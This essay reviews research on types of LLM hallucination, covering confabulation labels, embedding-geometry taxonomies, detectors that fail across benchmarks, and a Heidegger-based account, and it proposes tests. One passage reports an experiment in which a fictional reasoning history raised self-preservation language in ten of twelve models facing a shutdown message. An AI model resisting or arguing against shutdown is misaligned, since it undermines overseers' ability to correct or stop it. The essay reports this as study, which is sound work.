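Kim and colleagues applied the rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA without documents to consult. One version of the instructions asked only for a short answer. The other also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the wrong answers divided when the researchers used ten paraphrases.

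| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Adding a sentence that invited the model to say "I don't know" moved most confabulations into the expressed uncertainty category. The size of the shift depends partly on the labeling rule, because each question is asked 50 times (ten paraphrases at five randomness settings) and a single "I don't know" changes the label. A user who adds the same sentence to one question will probably see a smaller effect.

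Annotators don't have to judge what caused an error, so the test of agreement is whether the procedure gives the same label twice. Labels from about ten paraphrases matched those from all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. When the randomness settings changed, Llama gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The labels are stable enough to count as a good result, and most research groups could afford the procedure.

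### Lucky answers

One right answer among many may be luck. If a model doesn't know a fact but has a chance g of hitting the right answer with each wording, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n wordings is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

| Chance of a lucky answer per wording | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 3 right in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 0.01% |
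| 5% | 40% | 79% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 7% |

If a model had a 5% chance of guessing the right answer to each wording of a question, 40% of unknown facts would look known after 10 wordings and 79% after 30. In practice the figures are lower, because a model often repeats the same wrong answer.

If the model had a 5% chance of guessing each unknown fact correctly on each wording, 64% of the facts that still looked unknown after 10 wordings would be answered correctly by luck at least once in the next 20. The labels would then change far more than the kappa of 0.8 allows, so most confabulations must have a much lower chance of a lucky answer.

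The semantic illusions are more doubtful. For half of them, Gemma was right on no more than 17% of wordings and Llama on no more than 13%. A model that picked at random from six to eight plausible answers would do about as well. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average. This is evidence against accidental hints, but the models could still have guessed correctly by chance.

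Kim and colleagues call the share of confabulations an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since testing more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The bound holds if one right answer proves that the knowledge is accessible. If some answers are right by chance, the share of inaccessible facts could be higher than the share of confabulations.

A stricter rule could require at least three right answers out of ten. At a 5% guessing rate, this would cut the share of unknown facts that look known from 40% to about 1%. But a question the model gets right on 15% of wordings would pass only 18% of the time, so the stricter rule would also relabel most typical semantic illusions as unknown.

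It is better to measure how often the model matches the right answer by luck. The tester can compare the model's answers about one scientist's birth year with a different scientist's birth year, and count how often at least one wording of the question produces a coincidental match. This count will somewhat underestimate lucky matches, because the true answer to a question is usually a more plausible guess than the answer to another question.

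### Fourteen methods on two models

If the two kinds of error differ, existing methods should work better on one than on the other. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on both models, and involved the methods' own authors to make sure that the implementations were faithful. The methods saw only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. The researchers had four hypotheses:

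| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewording gives labels stable enough to study | supported |
| Methods detect and correct semantic illusions and confabulations to different degrees | supported |
| Hallucination detectors detect confident errors | not supported |
| Uncertainty in the model's wording reveals abstentions best, while confabulations require signals from inside the model | supported |

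Seven of the methods rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results when the model is not invited to say "I don't know".

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The methods corrected far more of the semantic illusions they detected (29.5%) than of the confabulations (3.9%). The standard deviation between methods was about 7 points for both types, so one unusual method is unlikely to explain the difference. With the invitation, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

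The evidence on detection is weaker. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods missed the two kinds of error about equally often. With it, they missed 50.4% of confabulations and 35.9% of semantic illusions. But only 4% of wrong answers were still confabulations in that condition, and the miss rates varied greatly between methods.

The failed hypothesis is better evidence about the detectors than about the taxonomy. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. This supports the paper's argument that detectors mostly measure uncertainty. The categories would have held up just as well if the detectors had scored confident errors highest, so the hypothesis was a weak test of them.

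### Is the result circular?

A confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't correct, so the failure of methods that vary the prompt to correct confabulations could simply follow from the definition. Kim and colleagues say that they used the paraphrases only for labelling, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't paraphrase, such as those that change how the model selects its words or read its internal state.

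The reply answers the narrow form of the objection but not a wider one. A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model has answered it correctly at least once, and as a confabulation if the model has failed it in every condition, including five settings for how it selects words. Almost any method that disturbs the model's output is more likely to produce an answer the model sometimes gives than one it has never given. Part of the gap between 29.5% and 3.9% therefore follows from the definitions, whichever methods the researchers use.

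Methods that supply outside knowledge offer a less circular test. If confabulations come from missing knowledge, documents should help even where rewording cannot. These methods corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, far more than any other group of methods, which supports the prediction. But they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added documents may not have contained the missing fact.

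Another possible explanation is that confabulations involve more obscure facts, which are harder to learn, guess and find in a document. SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA, so the gap could partly reflect which questions came from which set. To check, a tester could compare semantic illusions and confabulations from the same set, matching questions whose Wikipedia articles have similar numbers of links from other pages.

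An even better check would use a model whose training data is public. If confabulation means missing knowledge, the facts behind confabulations should be absent from the data or very rare, and the facts behind semantic illusions should be more common. Counting how often a fact occurs involves no rewording, so a clear difference in frequency would be independent evidence for separating the two categories.

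### Three types of failure in GPT-2

Some researchers look for types of hallucination in the numbers inside a model. GPT-2's smallest version represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Vectors for related words point in similar directions and form clusters. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposed three types of failure based on these clusters. A survey of 11 models found the kind of clusters the theory requires in all of them, but it didn't show that hallucinations produce the predicted patterns.

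To test that, Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had GPT-2 continue each one for up to 60 tokens.

| Type | Example of a prompt | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-drift: the context is weak and the text drifts towards generic words | "It is" | weak membership of clusters, short arrows |
| Wrong-well: the model commits to the wrong meaning | "The bank announced record levels of" | strong membership of clusters |
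| Coverage gap: the training data contain nothing like the request | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" | no cluster nearby |

The experiment measured each token both by its fixed position in GPT-2's vocabulary and by the model's internal state when it generated the token. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random choices.

Only coverage gaps stood out from the other types. In the vocabulary measure, their arrows differed in length from wrong-well arrows in 18 of 20 runs, or 14 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the internal states, coverage gaps had the shortest arrows in 19 runs, but the difference from centre-drift was significant in only 4. Centre-drift and wrong-well differed in at most 3 runs on any measure.

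This supports the taxonomy less than it may appear to. The taxonomy predicted that coverage gaps would be far from every cluster, but the difference was in the length of the arrows, which the predictions had linked to centre-drift. Korun also expected the patterns to appear in the internal states and not in the vocabulary measure, but the vocabulary measure showed the clearest difference.

Rare words are a simpler explanation for this result. The coverage-gap prompts contain unusual technical terms, which probably lead GPT-2 to continue with other uncommon words, and GPT-2 represents uncommon words with longer vectors. Korun acknowledges this possibility. Control prompts could test it by using equally rare words in sentences about subjects that the training data cover.

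The study also didn't check whether the prompts caused the intended failures. In the printed example, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which fits the sensible reading. If many of the wrong-well prompts produced ordinary text, the lack of a difference between types is weak evidence against the taxonomy.

Korun's statistical result is more solid. The 900 or so tokens for each type came from only 15 prompts, and tokens from the same prompt are no more independent than claims from the same conversation. When Korun counted each token separately, significant results appeared 4 to 16 times as often as when each prompt counted once. In the worst case, a difference between wrong-well and coverage gaps was significant in 80% of runs when tokens were counted separately, but in only 5% when each prompt counted once. Token-level tests alone would have made the taxonomy look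 successful.

All 20 runs of the experiment used the same prompts, so they couldn't show whether the result would hold with different ones. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, rescaled the internal states to make small differences easier to see. With the original 15 prompts per type, an entropy measure separated centre-drift from coverage gaps in 65% of runs after correction. With 30 prompts per type, it did so in only 5%.

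Average closeness to the nearest cluster did follow the expected order, with wrong-well highest, centre-drift in the middle and coverage gaps lowest. This measure separated wrong-well from coverage gaps in 40% of runs after correction, and wrong-well from centre-drift in 15%. However, three averages would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and closeness became the main measure only after entropy had failed. The result needs to be tested on new prompts before it can count as a confirmed prediction.

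The follow-up also handled one prediction well. Korun had suggested that the difference between centre-drift and wrong-well might be hidden in particular components of the internal states, and had specified what would count against the idea. The difference appeared in none of the six groups of components tested, and Korun rejected the idea. The remaining suggestion is that the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is too small to show the difference. Running the same prompts on the largest version, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, would be a fair test. If the difference didn't appear there either, moving the prediction to a still larger model would make it hard to refute.

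### Detectors that fail on a new benchmark

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, also classifies errors by geometry, but uses a separate program that turns whole questions and answers into lists of numbers. The taxonomy has three types. In unfaithfulness, the answer ignores a supplied document. In what Marín calls confabulation, the answer invents content unrelated to the subject, such as claiming that the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, is the "Federal Department of Inflation Control". In a factual error, the answer has the right subject but a wrong detail, such as an incorrect limit on insured deposits. Marín predicts that geometry will reveal the first two types but not factual errors.

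One detector calculates the average direction from questions to correct answers, then flags answers that lie in an unusual direction from their questions. Marín calibrated it on each of three datasets in turn, testing it on all three each time. Two came from HaluEval, a benchmark for which GPT-3.5 wrote false answers on request, and the third was TruthfulQA. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a random false answer as more unusual than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

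| Calibrated on | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The detector scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on its own set but averaged 0.50 on the others. Marín concludes that it had learned how a model writes when told to invent an answer, not what makes an answer false. This resembles the entropy result that disappeared when Korun added prompts. In both cases, a pattern that seemed to characterize a category was specific to one set of texts.

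The detector did much better on 142 pairs of answers about finance, medicine and law, scoring 0.96 without separate calibration for each subject. Marín takes this as evidence that genuine confabulations have a common signature. But a person wrote the false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct ones, so the detector may have been distinguishing human writing from a model's. Marín uses the same kind of explanation to dismiss the high scores on HaluEval. The same person or model should write both answers in each pair.

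The prediction about factual errors also has mixed support. Marín cites a score of 0.478 on TruthfulQA, no better than guessing, from a measure based on the angle between question and answer. The direction-based detector scored 0.76 on the same benchmark when calibrated on it. Either geometry can reveal some factual errors, or TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in style. Researchers testing the prediction have to name the measure in advance, because otherwise they could cite whichever one failed to detect the errors.

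### Categories from Heidegger

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) starts from philosophy rather than measurements. Martin Heidegger argued that people understand things by living among them. They understand a hammer as something to build with, place events in a past, present and future, and see a situation differently depending on their mood. The transformer, the design behind most language models, instead learns how words relate to other words.

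Ackermann and Emanuilov call transformers' representation of meaning "flat". In their view, nothing in that representation rules out Aristotle learning from Galileo, because both names often occur in texts about astronomy and philosophy. They conclude that transformers will always hallucinate, and that the errors will cluster where human understanding depends on the structures Heidegger described. They list six of these structures, predict a failure for each, and illustrate the failures with text from GPT-4.

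| Structure | Predicted failure | GPT-4's text | Hallucination under the working definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporality | anachronism, scrambled event order | a man puts on his coat, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera | no |
| Mood | failure to sustain a mood | a woman alone in the dark thinks about the gas bill and decides to watch a comedy special | no |
| Practical use of things | absurd use of objects | a man without an umbrella takes sunscreen because of heavy rain | no |
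| Relations between things | losing track of stated relations | a flashlight is on the shelf, though the prompt puts it in a drawer | yes |
| Thrownness (being born into a time and place) | cultural or historical anachronism | a boy in Cold War East Berlin learns that capitalism is best | no |
| Disclosure | invented facts | Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950 | yes |

A seventh example, about social relations, has no matching prediction in their list.

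These examples are weak evidence because each prompt has only one output, with no controls and no count of how often GPT-4 failed. Ackermann and Emanuilov respond to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that the examples belong to a framework with testable predictions, but that doesn't show that the outputs are typical. Most of the outputs also continue stories, so they make no claim about the real world. The opera sentence is odd, but its events could happen in that order. The sentence about the gas bill is a single continuation, so it can't show whether a model sustains a mood across turns.

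The categories also overlap. Curie died in 1934, so the claim about 1950 is an anachronism as well as an invented fact. The claim that Aristotle studied under Galileo could belong to temporality, thrownness or disclosure. Two annotators might well label these examples differently, and the paper includes no check for this.

The paper's one experiment measured self-preservation language and did not test the taxonomy's predictions. Twelve models received a message about being shut down, in three versions with ten trials each. One version was neutral, another began with a fictional history of the model's reasoning, and the third reminded the model that it had no self or goals. The fictional history increased self-preservation language in 10 of the 12 models, and the reminder reduced it in most.

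This result shows that a model's text follows its context, which few people would dispute. It doesn't measure event order or whether models lose a mood over several turns. Ackermann and Emanuilov connect the result to mood because the longer prompt made emotional language more likely. If anything, that suggests models can maintain a tone.

The prediction about historical and cultural context has some outside support. Underwood and colleagues found that no model they tested represented the past fully persuasively. Models trained only on historical text write much worse than commercial ones, but they did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to answers from the period. Changing the training data therefore reduced one form of the failure, which is hard to explain if the architecture alone causes it.

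### Did the ordering prediction come true?

The prediction that models scramble the order of events is the easiest to check. It is false if it means that transformers can't put events in order. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, GPT-5 sorted every list of presidents correctly once it reasoned at medium effort. Even models that didn't reason first usually put most pairs in the right order, so "scrambled" is a poor description of their mistakes.

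The results on the presidents are enough to refute the claim that the architecture can't represent a historical order at all. A weaker prediction could still be true, that models have more trouble with time than with other things of equal difficulty, because the presidents form a memorised sequence and nobody tested the lists of separate twentieth-century events with extended reasoning.

Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate such successes. They argue that further training, search tools and step-by-step reasoning are "scaffolding" that hides the limit without removing it. Search might supply Galileo's date of birth, for example, but the model could still write an impossible story from a more abstract prompt. They accept that current models are less likely to fall for the Aristotle question, and attribute this to added checks.

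The reply makes sense for some additions. If a model sends the events to a separate sorting program, for example, the correct order shows little about the model. But further training changes only the transformer's weights, not its architecture, and extended reasoning is text that the transformer itself writes and then reads. If either makes a model sort correctly, a transformer has done the sorting, and a claim about what transformers can't do has to account for that.

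The reply makes the claim untestable if every error counts as evidence of the limit and every success is taken to mean that the limit is hidden. Ackermann and Emanuilov come close to this when they attribute correct and incorrect answers to the same mechanism and treat switching between them as a sign of flatness. They could make the claim testable by stating beforehand which additions count as scaffolding and where errors should return when those additions are removed. Their proposal to test base models, which have had only the initial training on text, is a start.

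Their claim that a transformer has no way to abstain is also wrong as a description of behaviour. A transformer has to produce another token, but the next tokens can be "I don't know". When Kim and colleagues invited two fairly small models to say so, the share of wrong answers in which the models expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

The taxonomy is currently a list of places to look for errors, some of them good. There is no evidence that its categories are reliable, respond to different remedies, or share the cause the theory gives them. The strong form of the ordering prediction has failed, and the prediction about mood has not been tested.

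### A test that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment has to compare time with something equally hard. Otherwise, errors in event order could come from missing dates, trouble with long lists or a preference for certain positions. Sakhawat and colleagues show how easily these causes can be confused. Their models did worse when a story mentioned the later of two events first. DeepSeek's accuracy, for instance, was 41.5% on such pairs and 54.3% on the others. But the effect was not significant for any of the four models after the researchers controlled for the distance between the sentences and the type of relation. A different analysis, which also considered whether the text contained time cues, found a significant effect for three of them. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the numbered list of events contradicted the true order, whichever event the story told first, so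 its errors probably came from position in the list.

Invented facts would give much tighter control. A tester could make up 200 tunnels and assign each a number between 1800 and 1999. The tester would then train one copy of an open base model on the numbers as opening years, as in "The Marrow Tunnel opened in 1931," and another copy on the numbers as lengths, as in "The Marrow Tunnel is 1931 metres long." Both training sets would contain the same names and numbers equally often.

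The tester would then take these steps:

1. Ask each copy for every number separately, and keep only the tunnels that both copies know.
2. Draw lists of five tunnels and shuffle them, using the same lists and the same shuffled orders for both copies.
3. Ask one copy to sort by opening year and the other by length. A few solved examples in the prompt would show the base models the format.
4. Repeat the lists with the numbers printed.
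5. Give both copies the same further training in following instructions, then run the lists again with and without extended reasoning.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Numbers from memory | Numbers printed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers have a special difficulty with time | more errors with years than with lengths | the gap may close, because years can be sorted as plain numbers |
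| The model has trouble using numbers it recalls | about equal errors | few errors in either version |
| The model has trouble sorting | about equal errors | errors remain in both versions |

The first step rules out missing knowledge. As in the event-ordering example, detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 150 pairs of lists, and more if the lists share many tunnels. The tester should also repeat the training several times with the numbers reassigned, since two copies can differ by chance.

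One remaining bias is that the model may have had more practice at sorting years than tunnel lengths, because ordinary training text contains many timelines and few lists of tunnels by length. This extra practice could hide a small difficulty with time. Including a second quantity that people often rank, such as population, would show how much practice matters.

The same tunnels can test the claim that errors return when a prompt is more abstract. Suppose the Marrow Tunnel opened before the Tarn Tunnel. The tester asks how the finished Tarn Tunnel influenced the original design of the Marrow Tunnel, and counts how often the model accepts the false premise. The copy of the model that learned lengths gets a question that wrongly assumes the Marrow Tunnel is longer. Each question with a false premise again needs a version with a true premise as a control.

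If the years copy accepted many more false premises than the lengths copy, and the gap remained after further training, Ackermann and Emanuilov would have the evidence they lack. If both copies accepted them equally often, the problem would be a general failure to check premises. Ackermann and Emanuilov could answer that a flat representation has trouble with lengths too, but their theory would then no longer predict that errors cluster around time.

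Testing whether a model maintains a mood takes several turns. The user could ask for a melancholy story and then request ten further passages, none requiring a change of tone. A control conversation would request the same story in the style of a police report. People who don't know the turn number would judge whether each passage still fits the requested mood or style. If the mood and the police style faded at the same rate, the model would be losing track of instructions in general. Human writers' passages for the same requests would show how much change of tone readers accept in an ordinary story.
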